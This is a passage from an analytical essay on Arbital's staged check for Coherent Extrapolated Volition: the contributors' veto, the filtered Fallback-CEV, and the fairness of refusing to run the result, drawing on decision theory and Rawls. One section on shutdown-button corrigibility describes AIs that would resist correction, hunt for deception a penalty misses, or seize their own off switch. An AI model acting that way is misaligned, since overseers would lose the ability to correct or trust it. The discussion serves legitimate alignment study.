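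If a Last Judge refuses, the builders have to choose a second attempt after learning that the first has failed. Yudkowsky listed some candidates in 2004, including an idealised generic human, the same human with a push toward altruism, and an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. In the staged check, the builders choose the second attempt beforehand, and the AI moves on to it without asking them.

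Specifying the second attempt in advance guards against what Yudkowsky called gerrymandering. He thought builders should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen solutions. A note on Arbital gives another reason to keep the attempts few. If a project kept redefining CEV because its answers made no sense, the version that finally passed after a dozen tries would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The same danger applies to a check that contributors can repeat. Allowing only two proposals reduces this risk, but it also means the procedure reaches a shutdown sooner.

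### What the sketch leaves open

Arbital describes this procedure only in prose, without a formula or program. Anyone who wanted to run it would first have to settle several things that the text leaves undefined.

The weights are unspecified, since "some mix" of three measures could mean almost any set of them. It is also unclear who gets a weight at all. Evelyn, who only decided not to oppose the project, belongs to the group that Arbital describes as collectively sponsoring the AI. But the vote goes to those who contributed, and if only work done counts, her weight is zero, whether or not she deserves a vote.

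The threshold is another problem. Arbital's test is whether the result is too horrible in a "non-relative sense", but people normally judge how horrible something is by comparing it with something else. A future could be worse than life today and still better than an empty universe. Contributors would reject that future if they set zero at today's world and accept it if they set zero at the empty universe. Even if they agreed on the zero, the AI would need a common unit before it could add one person's −10 to another's +20.

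The text also does not specify how to combine the contributors' judgments when they disagree. Suppose ten contributors have equal weight, and seven score a proposal +10 while three score it −30. A majority vote would pass it seven to three, but a rule based on the average score would reject it, since the average is (70 − 90) / 10 = −2. Giving each contributor a veto would also lead to rejection, and would probably block nearly every proposal if the project had thousands of contributors.

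CEV's rule for disagreement doesn't settle a vote. If people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI can leave the matter alone, but if the contributors disagree about Everyone-CEV, it must still either run it or not. The phrase "too horrible to be allowed" suggests that the proposal passes unless the contributors coherently object. The 2004 paper suggests the opposite default, because its Last Judge "has to say 'Yes' first". If the contributors were deeply divided, the default would decide the outcome.

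There is a similar gap when the AI is unsure what a proposal would lead to. It may predict a 90% chance of a future worth +10 and a 10% chance of one worth −100. The most likely future passes easily, but the average value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which fails. The procedure would need a rule for whether contributors judge the most likely future or the average.

Finally, the builders must decide how far to extrapolate the contributors. The LessWrong essay argues that no distance is objectively correct, and that one more insight could turn a person into a mind the original person could not understand. Contributors extrapolated only a short way may still reject a good future out of ignorance, as the American of 1800 would. If the AI extrapolates them much further, the living contributors may no longer recognise the vote as theirs.

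## How the contributors' vote is kept apart from bargaining

Even if the builders settled the weights and the threshold, the two votes could turn into a negotiation. The extrapolated majority might shape its proposal to barely pass the contributors' vote, and the contributors might reject a tolerable future because they expect a better one. Arbital proposes to prevent both by having the AI edit the people it extrapolates. If anyone in Everyone-CEV worries about the coming check, the AI deletes that worry and extrapolates the person without it. When the AI predicts the contributors' verdict, it also removes any thought that Fallback-CEV, or a fresh start after a shutdown, would suit them better.

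### What the majority would propose if it saw the veto coming

In a simple example, the majority acts as a single chooser between two possible futures. Future A is worth 100 to the majority and −50 to the contributors. Future B is worth 60 to the majority and +1 to the contributors. The contributors approve any future worth at least 0 to them.

If the majority foresees this threshold, it knows A would fail, so it proposes B, which passes. If the AI deletes that foresight, the majority proposes A, which it prefers by 40 points. The contributors reject A, and the AI moves on to Fallback-CEV. B never comes to a vote because the procedure doesn't let the majority propose its second choice after A fails.

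Whether anyone loses by this depends on what comes next. With invented values:

| What follows the rejection of A | Majority | Contributors | Compared with B (60 and +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback-CEV passes | 40 | +20 | Worse for the majority, better for the contributors |
| Fallback-CEV fails and the AI shuts down | 10 | −10 | Worse for both |

In the second row, the deletion has cost both sides a compromise that each would have preferred.

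One reason to accept this drawback is that a foreseen veto changes the proposal even if no one uses it. The contributors in the example never reject anything, yet they get the majority to drop A. Suppose Greek contributors would find a world without glorious deaths intolerable even after extrapolation. If humanity foresaw their veto, it would put some battles back into its proposal, and the Greeks would have edited the future despite the rule against amendments. Foresight also breaks the limit on the builders' influence. If contributors would predictably reject all but one of 1,024 possible futures, and the majority prefers that one to what follows a rejection, then the contributors choose the future by themselves and their single yes-or-no vote carries ten bits.

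There is also a safety reason for the first deletion. B scores only +1 because a majority that foresees the threshold gives up no more than it must. If it wants slaves, it will look for a form of slavery that the contributors can barely tolerate, or one that the AI's prediction of their verdict misses. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raise a similar worry in *Corrigibility* about AIs that might resist correction by their programmers. If programmers penalise deception, an AI with a reason to deceive them will search for a kind that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never runs the search. The first deletion applies the same idea, since a majority that ignores the check has no reason to disguise anything and proposes A openly.

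### Why hiding the check may not be enough

According to Arbital, the first deletion is meant to stop the check from having a "UDT influence" on the extrapolation and the actual future. UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In most theories of rational choice, an agent works out what situation it is in and then picks the best action for it. An updateless agent picks the best policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might face, and sticks to it after learning which situation it is in.

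The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose you have $100 and the coin lands heads. Paying now loses the money, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $5,050 on average (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100), while a policy of refusing was worth $100. An updateless agent pays on heads. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents following the two most common decision theories refuse, even though they would have endorsed paying if asked before the toss.

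The extrapolated majority consists of predictions inside the AI's computation, so this sort of reasoning could affect what it proposes. Extrapolating people as if someone had assured them that nobody would check the result keeps the veto out of their minds if they take the assurance at face value. But in Dai's theory, a decision-maker considers all the programs that might be running its decision procedure on the information it has, and picks the answer with the best results across the programs it cares about. One of those programs is the staged check, which gives people the assurance and then checks them anyway. An updateless majority would allow for this and still propose B. That would explain why Arbital has the AI remove the worry as well as the information.

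Philosophers dispute whether such reasoning is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticises a related theory by Yudkowsky and Soares. He discusses a case in which a predictor has filled two transparent boxes according to what it expects each person to do. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes for a guaranteed extra $1,000, although people who take only one usually leave with $1 million. If well-informed people reason as he recommends, hiding the check might be enough. The deletion would then be unnecessary but harmless, since it affects only people who have the worry.

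The contributors could use the same reasoning to bargain for more. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* analyses a game in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who accepts anything better than nothing will get $1. Contributors with a threshold of 0 are in much the same position when they get B. But a responder who predictably refuses anything below $9 will get $9 from a proposer who predicts this and maximises their own payoff. Likewise, if the contributors would predictably refuse anything below +30, the majority might offer a third future worth 45 to itself and +30 to them.

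It is unclear what should happen when both players reason this way. Yudkowsky informally suggests that the responder should accept any fair offer and accept unfair offers less often the worse they are. If $5 is fair, the responder might accept $4 with 83% probability, so a proposer who offers $4 expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from a fair split. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a formal solution. The staged check would therefore rest on an unsolved bargaining problem if both sides could foresee each other's choices.

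### Is a person without the worry still that person?

Extrapolation normally adds to what a person knows and has considered, but this deletion removes some of it. The man who planned to kill Steve is a partial precedent, but his own principles could lead him to endorse losing his hatred. The majority has no such reason to endorse losing its foresight, and losing it may prevent the majority from getting B.

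One defence of the deletion is that the worry it removes is about the procedure, not about what people value. A tenant who fears that her landlord will read her ballot may vote for the landlord's candidate, so a secret ballot is a better measure of what she wants. The comparison is imperfect because a secret ballot protects the tenant from the landlord, whereas the deletion only stops the majority from worrying about the veto, which the contributors can still use.

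The worry may also be hard to separate from decent motives. One person might choose B because the contributors would block A, and another because A would make the contributors miserable. The AI should delete the first reason and keep the second, but many people have both. Some are considerate largely because they expect to answer for what they do, to their neighbours or to God. If the AI removes all their concern about being held to account, it may get a more selfish proposal than humanity would really want*.

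Researchers have had related trouble designing an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. The majority's choice shows why this is difficult. Suppose the majority values A at 100, B at 60 and a rejection at 10. It is unsure of the contributors' standards and gives A a 30% chance of passing and B a 95% chance. Proposing A is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37, and proposing B is worth 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 10 = 57.5, so the majority proposes B.

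The AI could cancel the effect of the check by extrapolating people as though a rejection were worth 100 to them, the same as getting A. Proposing A is then worth 100 whether or not it passes, while proposing B is worth only 62, so the majority proposes A. But if the AI sets the value of a rejection too high, say at 120, proposing A is worth 114. Proposing a future vile enough to be sure to fail is worth 120, so the majority would propose that future in order to lose the vote.

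Soares and colleagues prove the corresponding results for a shutdown button. If the AI's reward for shutting down is too low, it will accept a loss to keep people from pressing the button, and if the reward is too high, it will accept a loss to make them press it. In their simplest model, they remove both incentives by matching the reward to the best the AI could do if nobody pressed the button, but they found no solution that met all their requirements. Thornley later proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024), suggesting that agents who meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways.

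Another approach is to have the reasoner treat the check as if it could not matter. *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, a forum discussion, describes a paperclip-making AI that acts as if the explosives meant to destroy it would not work. But a reasoner that ignores one fact can draw strange conclusions about others. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives the example of an AI that treats the chance of someone pressing its button as fixed at 25%. When an asteroid is 99% likely to hit Earth, the AI takes control of the button and commits to press it only if the asteroid hits, then reasons as though this had cut the chance of a hit to 25%.

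People in Everyone-CEV might make a similar mistake if the AI made them certain that their proposal would pass. They could infer that the contributors don't much mind slavery, since otherwise the contributors would reject A. Extrapolated people are only predictions and cannot seize a button, so the shutdown results don't apply directly. But instructing the AI to extrapolate people "as though they didn't have" the worry would not be precise enough.

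### Accepting a future without looking for a better one

The second deletion applies to the contributors. Suppose they score Everyone-CEV at +5 and Fallback-CEV at +20. Contributors who compare the two reject Everyone-CEV to get the future they prefer. Contributors who only ask whether Everyone-CEV meets the threshold accept it, so the AI never builds Fallback-CEV. If the majority scores Everyone-CEV at 100 and Fallback-CEV at 40, a vote by comparison means the majority loses 60 points so that the contributors gain 15.

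If contributors compared Fallback-CEV with a fresh start after a shutdown, and believed the fresh start would bring them a future worth +40, they would reject Fallback-CEV as well. Since they would probably control the fresh start, they could keep refusing humanity's proposals until they got a future of their own design.

Whether a future is too horrible to allow seems to depend at least partly on what would replace it, and a responsible contributor would normally want to know. The deletion leaves the decision to a mind that cannot weigh what its refusal would lead to. Judges in many courts also tell jurors to ignore a consequence, the likely sentence, when they decide whether someone is guilty. But guilt depends on what the defendant did, and the sentence doesn't change that.

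Taken literally, Arbital's removal of considerations about later options "being a better alternative" stops contributors from rejecting a proposal in the hope of something better, but lets them accept one for fear of something worse. If Everyone-CEV scores −5 and they expect a rejection to lead to −80, they could accept the −5. Arbital's aim of finding out whether the proposal is too horrible in a "non-relative sense" suggests a stricter reading, on which they must reject it. The literal reading seems better because it still prevents contributors from holding out for a future they like more, without making them reject the lesser evil.

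Arbital also repeats the first deletion, but not the second, before the vote on Fallback-CEV. The second presumably applies to both votes, since it already mentions redevelopment after a shutdown. Otherwise, the contributors could compare Fallback-CEV with their plans for a fresh start, and the +40 would beat the +20.

Stopping contributors from comparing proposals gives more power to whoever decides the order of the proposals. With scores of +5 and +20, Everyone-CEV wins if it comes first, but Fallback-CEV wins if the builders put it first instead. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports a large theoretical literature on the same effect in legislatures, in which whoever sets the agenda has almost dictatorial power over people who vote sincerely, and much less over people who vote strategically. It adds that strategic voting protects people less under the wider range of agendas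 that real parliaments use. The second deletion makes the contributors vote sincerely, so the order matters a great deal. Arbital puts the unfiltered proposal first, which favours humanity as a whole.

### Who gains when the alternative is terrible

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) gave the classic analysis of votes like this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They imagine an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and can offer voters only one proposal. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level the law has already set, called the reversion point. Voters therefore approve any budget that is at least as good for them as the reversion point, even if they would much prefer something else.

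Suppose the deciding voter wants a budget of $50 million and dislikes equal amounts above and below it equally. If a rejection would leave the schools with $30 million, the superintendent can get $70 million approved. If it would leave them with nothing, the superintendent can get $100 million, twice what the voter wants. A worse reversion point lets the superintendent get a larger budget approved. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters can be better off when an official may raise some taxes without their approval, because a rejection then does them less harm. Oregon law tied the amount a school district could spend without a vote to a base from 1916, and Romer and Rosenthal expected districts with a low base to spend more, other things being equal.

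In the staged check, a majority with foresight would be in the superintendent's position. If the contributors expected a rejection to lead to −80, they would accept any proposal above that, including A at −50, so the majority would gain from anything that made rejection look worse. A fixed threshold removes this leverage, because contributors reject A however bad the alternative is. This is the main argument for the stricter reading of the second deletion.

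The first deletion already partly separates the vote from bargaining, though, because a majority that doesn't think about the check can't plan to exploit the contributors' fear of what follows a shutdown. On the literal reading, the contributors might still accept A because −50 is better than −80, but nobody would have deliberately put them in that position. How often they would face such a choice depends on how bad a shutdown would really be.

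### What "too horrible" is measured from

The contributors' judgment is supposed to be a kind of satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term in the 1950s, gave the example of someone selling a house who sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. But Simon thought that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when they are scarce, so even a satisficer's standard partly reflects the alternatives.

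Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest the same thing. Arbital reports that people accepted an offer of $2 out of $10 only 27% of the time, but were far more likely to accept it when they knew that the rules didn't allow the proposer to offer more. Extrapolation might change this habit of judging an offer by what else the proposer could have offered, but there is no obvious reason to think it is a mistake that more knowledge would correct.

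An entirely non-relative threshold is even harder to define because, as Soares and colleagues note, adding a constant to all of someone's utilities leaves their preferences the same. If we add 60 to every score the contributors give, A rises from −50 to +10 and passes, although nobody's preferences have changed. The contributors' preferences alone therefore don't determine where zero is. The builders have to tie zero to some actual or possible state of the world, and the contributors then compare each proposal with that state.

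The zero point could be extinction, the present, or a history in which nobody built this AI. Say the contributors value extinction at 0, the history without the AI at 25 and the present at 40. A future worth 30 passes against the first two but fails against the present, and a future worth 10 passes only against extinction.

Extinction looks too lenient as a baseline for the vote, because contributors who add up everyone's welfare might prefer the slaveowners' future, with its billions of flourishing humans, to an empty universe. The present has the advantage of being familiar to everyone, but a future could be better than today overall and still have slaves in it. Nobody can choose to keep the world as it is now, either.

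The history without the AI seems to fit the builders' responsibility best, because it measures the difference their project made. It also fits Arbital's later appeal to whether the builders would "regret ever having built the thing". However, its value depends on what other people would have done. If a careless rival would otherwise have built a worse AI, the zero point drops, and the contributors have to accept futures they would have rejected in a safer world. This brings back much of the pressure from bad alternatives that a fixed threshold was supposed to remove.

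The contributors could avoid choosing a zero point if they judged some things intolerable in themselves. They might hold that nobody may own and hurt a sentient being, however happy the owners are and whatever would happen otherwise. This is probably the most natural meaning of "non-relative". It would differ from the bill of rights that Yudkowsky refused to write, because the AI would find the rule in the contributors' extrapolated judgment. But any future with trillions of people carries some small chance that somebody keeps a slave. The contributors could not reject every such future, so they would still need to decide how much slavery, and how great a risk of it, is too much.

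## The second proposal: leaving out those who would ignore everyone else

If the contributors find Everyone-CEV too horrible, the AI repeats the extrapolation of all living humans but leaves some of them out. Arbital describes those left out briefly as the parts that would act "unilaterally and without any concern for others" if they had unchecked power, and at more length as decision processes that, in such a position, "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". The AI uses what remains as the base for Fallback-CEV.

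### What the filter removes

The AI predicts what each extrapolated person would do if they alone were in charge of everything and nobody could resist, and it leaves out those who would ignore everyone else. People's current behaviour is only evidence for that prediction. A law-abiding neighbour fails the test if he behaves well only because others could punish him. Because the AI tests people after extrapolation, a local tyrant passes if more knowledge and reflection would make him considerate.

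Both descriptions combine two failings, not consulting people and not caring about them. The natural reading removes only people who have both:

| With unchecked power, the person would | Care about others | Not care about others |
|---|---|---|
| Consult others | Stays | Stays |
| Not consult others | Stays | Goes |

On a lenient reading, the filter would keep a benevolent despot who never asked anyone's opinion but made sure everyone lived well. It would also keep an official who followed everyone's extrapolated wishes to the letter but did not care whether they were happy. A stricter filter would remove both, but Arbital's proposal is for "the minimum possible filter", which favours the lenient reading.

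The filter can also remove part of a person. Arbital refers to "weighted portions" of decision processes without explaining how the weights work. Suppose that 10 people in 100 are entirely considerate, and the other 90 are each four-fifths indifferent and one-fifth considerate. Removing the indifferent parts leaves the 90 with 18 votes between them, so the 10 people's share of the vote rises from a tenth to more than a third (10 out of 28). If the AI removed everyone who was mostly indifferent, the 10 would decide alone. If it instead removed the indifferent parts and then gave everyone a full vote again, the 90 would still outnumber the 10 by nine to one, but only their considerate parts would vote.

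People removed from the base may still live well in the resulting future, if those who remain want* that for them. Arbital, discussing whether to extrapolate only the contributors, notes that leaving out people's volitions "isn't the same as saying we shouldn't care". But the people removed have no say in how the others treat them.

### An objection that defeats itself

In Arbital's example, Alice, who did not contribute to the project, demands that the builders altruistically include the version of her that would act against them if it had power. They agree to try, and Everyone-CEV includes her with full weight. But if this turns out badly enough, she has no "coherent interpersonal grounds" to rebuke them for leaving her out of the second proposal. Arbital calls this "poetic justice", because if it is acceptable to act unilaterally, the builders may unilaterally remove the people who would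 do so.

The argument assumes that Alice would ignore everyone if she could, and that she thinks this would be acceptable. It also assumes that a complaint must rest on a principle that the person complaining accepts. On these assumptions, she can't complain that the builders ignored her, because by her own standard the powerful may ignore anyone.

The assumption about what she finds acceptable is the weakest. People often do things they believe are wrong. A man might know that power would make him a tyrant, be ashamed of it, and sincerely ask the builders to keep a principle he would break himself. Extrapolation narrows the gap between what people believe and what they do by giving them more self-control, but the filter still tests what they would do rather than what they would defend. Someone with no principles is easier to answer, because although he can demand a place without contradicting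 himself, he gives the builders no reason to grant it.

### Rawls on intolerant sects

The philosopher John Rawls examines a very similar argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). He asks whether a religious sect that would suppress other faiths may complain when those faiths suppress it. He thinks it may not, because "a person's right to complain is limited to violations of principles he acknowledges himself".

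He then considers how the sect might defend itself. An intolerant man can say that everyone should obey God and accept the truth. This principle is general, so he asks for nothing that he denies to others. Alice could likewise say that whoever knows the best future should bring it about, and that she knows it. The builders have wronged her under that principle, because they acted unilaterally and were mistaken.

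Rawls answers by imagining an "original position" in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own convictions or their place in it. Nobody there would let one person's view of religious truth bind everyone else. This is a good answer, but it relies on a standard of fairness that Alice may reject. The builders' argument was attractive because it relied only on her own standard.

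The comparison with a sect is also imperfect. A sincere inquisitor cares about the souls of the people he persecutes, so the filter might not exclude him under the lenient reading.

Rawls argues that even when the intolerant have no right to complain about being suppressed, that alone does not entitle others to suppress them. He thinks anyone may object when someone loses an equal liberty without sufficient reason, and that just citizens must uphold a just constitution even when others are disposed to act unjustly. So a bystander who would never ignore anyone could object to Alice's exclusion, and Alice's hypocrisy would not answer that objection.

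The builders therefore need another premise, that including Alice is dangerous. Rawls holds that the tolerant may restrict an intolerant sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are at risk. For restrictions on religious liberty, he requires evidence of a kind everyone can accept that the harm is reasonably certain or imminent.

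Being left out seems to deprive Alice of a liberty, even if she can still live as she likes and only gives up a say over everyone else. Rawls's equal liberties include an equal part in the process that establishes the laws. A share in the extrapolation looks very much like that, and CEV would settle far more than a constitution does.

### Does the scenario supply the danger?

A selfish majority of 90% would clearly endanger somebody. Rawls expects an intolerant sect to become more tolerant over time as its members benefit from free institutions, unless it is strong enough to impose its will at once or grows too fast. Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People*, calls this expectation "empirically dubious". He points to the Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic, where extremist groups helped bring down the democracies that tolerated them, and he suspects that living on the fringe of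 society makes such people more radical.

The builders do not have to settle that dispute. A 90% majority with a superintelligence to carry out its wishes could impose its will immediately, and the extrapolation has already exposed its members to every argument that might change their minds. Rawls expects such people to change through years of living under just institutions. The extrapolation may not have included those years, but the AI would act long before they could have an effect. Rawls calls a case like this a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

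However, the builders cannot appeal to self-protection, because in the slaveowners' future living humans have rights and artificial people suffer. The builders need a right to protect others. Rawls offers some support, since he allows people to deny an equal liberty in order to prevent a greater injustice, and enslaving a whole class of people is surely worse than removing some voters. But the builders would have to show that artificial people have a claim to liberty, and they cannot do that by pointing to Alice's selfishness.

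The filter can also remove people who pose no danger. Suppose only 2% of people are like Alice, and the horror in Everyone-CEV comes from the extrapolated wishes of the other 98%. The AI would still remove the 2%, even though their small share of the extrapolation threatened nobody. The contributors' refusal shows that Everyone-CEV is intolerable, but not whose wishes made it so. To meet Rawls's standard, the AI would have to check that removing these particular people prevents the horror, and Arbital's procedure has no such step. The second vote only tests whether the new proposal is tolerable.

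It is also hard to get evidence that someone would ignore everyone else. Rousseau would not tolerate religions that taught there was no salvation outside the church, because he held that nobody could live in peace with people they believed to be damned. Rawls replies that experience has not confirmed this, and that a psychological argument, however plausible, is not enough to justify intolerance. A superintelligence should predict people much better than Rousseau did, but Alice could not check its prediction about how an extrapolated version of her would behave with powers nobody has ever had.

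Some philosophers would not accept even a real danger as sufficient reason to leave people out. McKinnon (2013), in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, argues that a state run on Rawls's principles must tolerate certain types of citizen even when they threaten its stability. Her argument is harder to apply here, because a state can keep watching such citizens and act later, whereas nobody may be able to act once a superintelligence has carried out the majority's wishes.

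### Alice, Bob and Carol

Two more people, Bob and Carol, would both pass the filter. With unchecked power, Bob would consult every living human and make sure they all lived well, but he would also create artificial people, own them, and hurt them when he felt like it. Carol would consult living humans too, but she would protect any artificial people from owners like Bob.

The AI discards Alice and keeps Carol. Whether it keeps Bob depends on whom "others" includes and how much concern for them he needs:

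| | Living humans | Everyone affected, where some concern is enough | Everyone affected, where each one must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Bob | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Carol | Stays | Stays | Stays |

If "others" means living humans, Bob passes. He may pass even if it includes the people he would create, because the proposal, as Arbital briefly describes it, removes only those without "any concern for others", and Bob has plenty of concern for some of them. He fails only if the AI requires concern for each being that his actions would affect. That test would also remove people who are kind to every human but indifferent to chickens, who might be a large part of humanity.

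If Bob stays, the second proposal can be as bad as the first. Suppose that 100 people include 30 like Alice, 60 like Bob and 10 like Carol, so 90% accept slavery. After the AI removes the 30 Alices, about 86% of those left (60 of 70) still accept it. If there had been 85 Alices and 5 Bobs instead, the 10 Carols would make up two-thirds of those left.

Arbital does not specify which mixture the selfish majority has. Its members endorse a future in which they themselves have rights, which sounds like Bob. But an Alice who could not rule alone might accept that future as a compromise.

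A rule that ignores how strongly people feel would make matters worse. The essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that always picks the option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people agreed on everything and thought it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%, this AI would hurt them as much as possible. CEV takes into account how strongly people feel, which would help against a majority that barely cares, but much less if the Bobs greatly enjoy owning people.

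The filter does remove one serious threat. It would discard the people who prefer hell for everyone else, so they could no longer use that preference to extort the others in Bostrom's parliament. But it might keep a man who would torment a despised tenth of humanity and look after the rest, for the same reason it might keep Bob.

The contributors therefore need a second vote, since passing the filter does not make a proposal tolerable.

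The builders could instead write the filter so that it clearly excludes Bob. This would give up the minimal filter that Arbital calls for, and Bob would have a better complaint than Alice. He would consult the builders if he held power, so by refusing to consult him they break a principle he accepts, that living people should consult one another. The argument that the objection is self-defeating therefore works only against Alice, though Bob may be the greater danger to artificial people.

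The builders can still argue that Bob should have no say because of what he would do to his slaves. I think that argument is consistent, and it may well be the better one morally, but it requires the builders to condemn Bob for the content of his values. CEV was designed to leave such judgments to extrapolated humanity.

### Would the builders pass their own filter?

The builders are nearly in the position that the test imagines, and they use it to exclude people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "paradox of drawing the limits", which arises from the idea that toleration is reciprocal and so does not extend to the intolerant. The filter has a similar problem, because if excluding anyone counts as ignoring them, everyone who supports the filter fails it, and only those who would have included Alice remain.

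On the lenient reading, the builders avoid this. They gave Alice a full share in the first proposal and can still care about her welfare after removing her from the second, whereas she would have ignored them from the start. They also follow a rule they could accept if someone else applied it to them.

The builders' motives matter too, because the test imagines a world in which nobody can fight back. Some of the reasons Arbital gives for choosing whose values to extrapolate depend on who can make trouble. It leaves out the dead partly because the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", although extrapolated humanity could still decide to include him. A builder who included people only to avoid their anger would have no reason to include anyone once he had unchecked power. Including small children and isolated tribes is better evidence of concern for others, since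 they cannot help or hinder the project.

Individual contributors might also fail the filter. A funder who, like Alice, was indifferent to others would lose his place in the base for Fallback-CEV, but he would keep his vote as a contributor, because Arbital does not filter that vote. If the AI weighted contributors by work done and he had done 60% of it, he would have the largest say over a proposal that excluded him. The reply to Alice does not apply to him, because it assumes that she contributed nothing. The builders could also filter the contributors' vote, but a funder who suspected that he would fail would then have less reason to pay for the project.

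## Does fairness oblige the builders to run the result?

If the contributors also reject Fallback-CEV, the AI shuts down, and nobody gets the future either proposal described. Arbital anticipates the objection that fairness demands running Fallback-CEV even if the contributors would not like it. It replies, "Our own power may not be used against us", and adds that fairness does not oblige the builders to run something they would regret having built.

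### What Alice could say

Alice, who did not contribute, has a better case than that one-sentence protest suggests. The builders control the AI because they could program or raise money, and neither skill qualifies them to decide what happens to everyone else. They announced that all living people would count equally, and partly because of that, rivals held back, regulators gave permission and neighbours put up with the risk. Now the result has gone against the builders and they are cancelling it, although they would have told the losers to accept a result that favoured the builders.

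She could also quote Arbital, which says that one purpose of CEV is to let people agree now on what a later group should do with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Arbital suggests "commitment mechanisms" or checks and balances to keep that group to the plan. Giving the group a veto would let it out of the commitment these mechanisms are meant to enforce.

A gambler who owns the roulette wheel and can call off the bet after the ball has landed has an unfair advantage, even if the wheel is balanced. The same advantage appears in a simple calculation. Suppose Everyone-CEV has a 90% chance of being a good future, worth 100 to a builder and 80 to a member of the majority, and a 10% chance of being the slaveowners' future, worth −50 to the builder and 100 to the member of the majority. A shutdown is worth 0 to both, and there is no second proposal.

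| Expected value | Builder | Member of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| The result always runs | 85 | 82 |
| The builders may refuse it | 90 | 72 |

Both still gain from the project, but the veto costs the member of the majority 10 points and gives the builder only 5.

### What accepting a procedure commits people to

Alice can use Rawls to argue that a fair procedure settles the matter. In *A Theory of Justice*, he points out that whether a defendant committed a crime doesn't depend on the trial, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Gambling is an example of what Rawls calls pure procedural justice, where there is no independent right answer. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever money each has at the end is fairly theirs.

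If CEV is like a series of fair bets, builders who refuse to run its result are like gamblers who lose and refuse to pay. But Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure. Nobody may take a man's money just because he would have lost it in a fair game. In CEV, the AI only predicts what people would want* if they voted or spent years reflecting, and nobody actually does either. Alice can answer that people agreed to a prediction, and the AI did make one. This is a reasonable answer for those who agreed, but most people never will have.

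Rawls also thought that lawmaking, even under a just constitution, was more like a trial than like gambling, because a law can be unjust however fairly a majority passed it. He held that citizens should still normally obey an unjust law, as long as the injustice stays within certain limits and the same people don't always bear it. On this view, losing alone doesn't entitle builders to refuse a result, but they may have grounds to refuse one that goes beyond those limits. The contributors' test of whether a future is "too horrible to be allowed" looks like an attempt to find those limits.

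The philosopher Richard Wollheim described a related puzzle in "A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy" (1962). He pictured democracy as a machine that takes in citizens' choices and returns a single choice. A citizen votes for policy A because he thinks it is right, but the machine returns policy B. Because he believes in democracy, he now thinks the country should adopt B. But he has heard no new argument against A, so he still thinks the country should adopt A, and it cannot do both. Dropping A would mean treating the vote as proof that he was wrong, while dropping B would make him seem to believe in democracy only when he wins.

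CEV would be a real version of the machine Wollheim imagined. A builder who believes that nobody may own a person, and also that a superintelligence should do what humanity coherently wants*, would face Wollheim's puzzle as soon as the machine produced the slaveowners' future.

Wollheim's solution was to separate principles for judging a policy by its content, such as "murder is wrong", from principles for judging it by its source, such as "the country should do what the people choose". He argued that someone can hold both judgments without contradiction if each rests on a different kind of principle and the principles themselves are compatible. But the builder must still decide whether to run the AI, and the consistency of his judgments doesn't settle that.

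In practice, people who believe in democracy seem to decide whether to go along with a vote they lost by how much is at stake. They pay a tax they voted against, but they should refuse to take part in massacring a minority even if the majority voted for it, and refusing does not show that they never believed in voting. Likewise, the builders could refuse to run the result without showing that they never believed in the process, as long as they refused only horrific results and not every result they disliked.

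Yudkowsky avoids part of the puzzle because he never gives the machine's answer that sort of authority. In 2004 he wrote that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. It would be something humans had built that reflects humanity "in an odd but useful way". But if the result has no authority, Alice can ask why everyone else should have stood aside for it. The best answer is probably that counting everyone equally gives people less to fight over than any other arrangement. In that case, the builders' duty comes from an agreement and depends on what they agreed to.

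### Off switches and steering wheels

An earlier form of the own-power reply appears in the 2004 paper, where Yudkowsky lets programmers refuse to run a CEV but not tinker with it. He wrote that he could always choose not to do something, "even halt work already begun", and called this his "unalienable right". He summed up the rule as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The right lasts until someone makes the last decision and sets the AI irrevocably in motion.

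The 2004 version rests on the programmer's right not to act, which he would have regardless of who owned the AI. The later reply appeals instead to whose power it is. Both versions depend on three premises, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

The first is that refusing differs from imposing. In an example from Plato's *Republic*, a friend lends you his weapons while he is sane, goes mad, and asks for them back. You should not return them, though they are his and you said you would, but you may not use them to fight your own battles either. Similarly, the ability to shut down would let an AI refuse to carry out humanity's extrapolated values without letting it impose its own.

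A less favourable comparison is with an election official who refuses to publish the result. He hasn't changed any votes, but he decides who governs, because the old government stays in office. The builders would have similar control by refusing to run the result if nobody else could build a superintelligence, and Arbital's plan makes this likely. In that plan, an earlier AI has already ended the immediate danger through a "pivotal act". If that act stopped everyone else's projects, nobody else could finish the work if the builders stopped.

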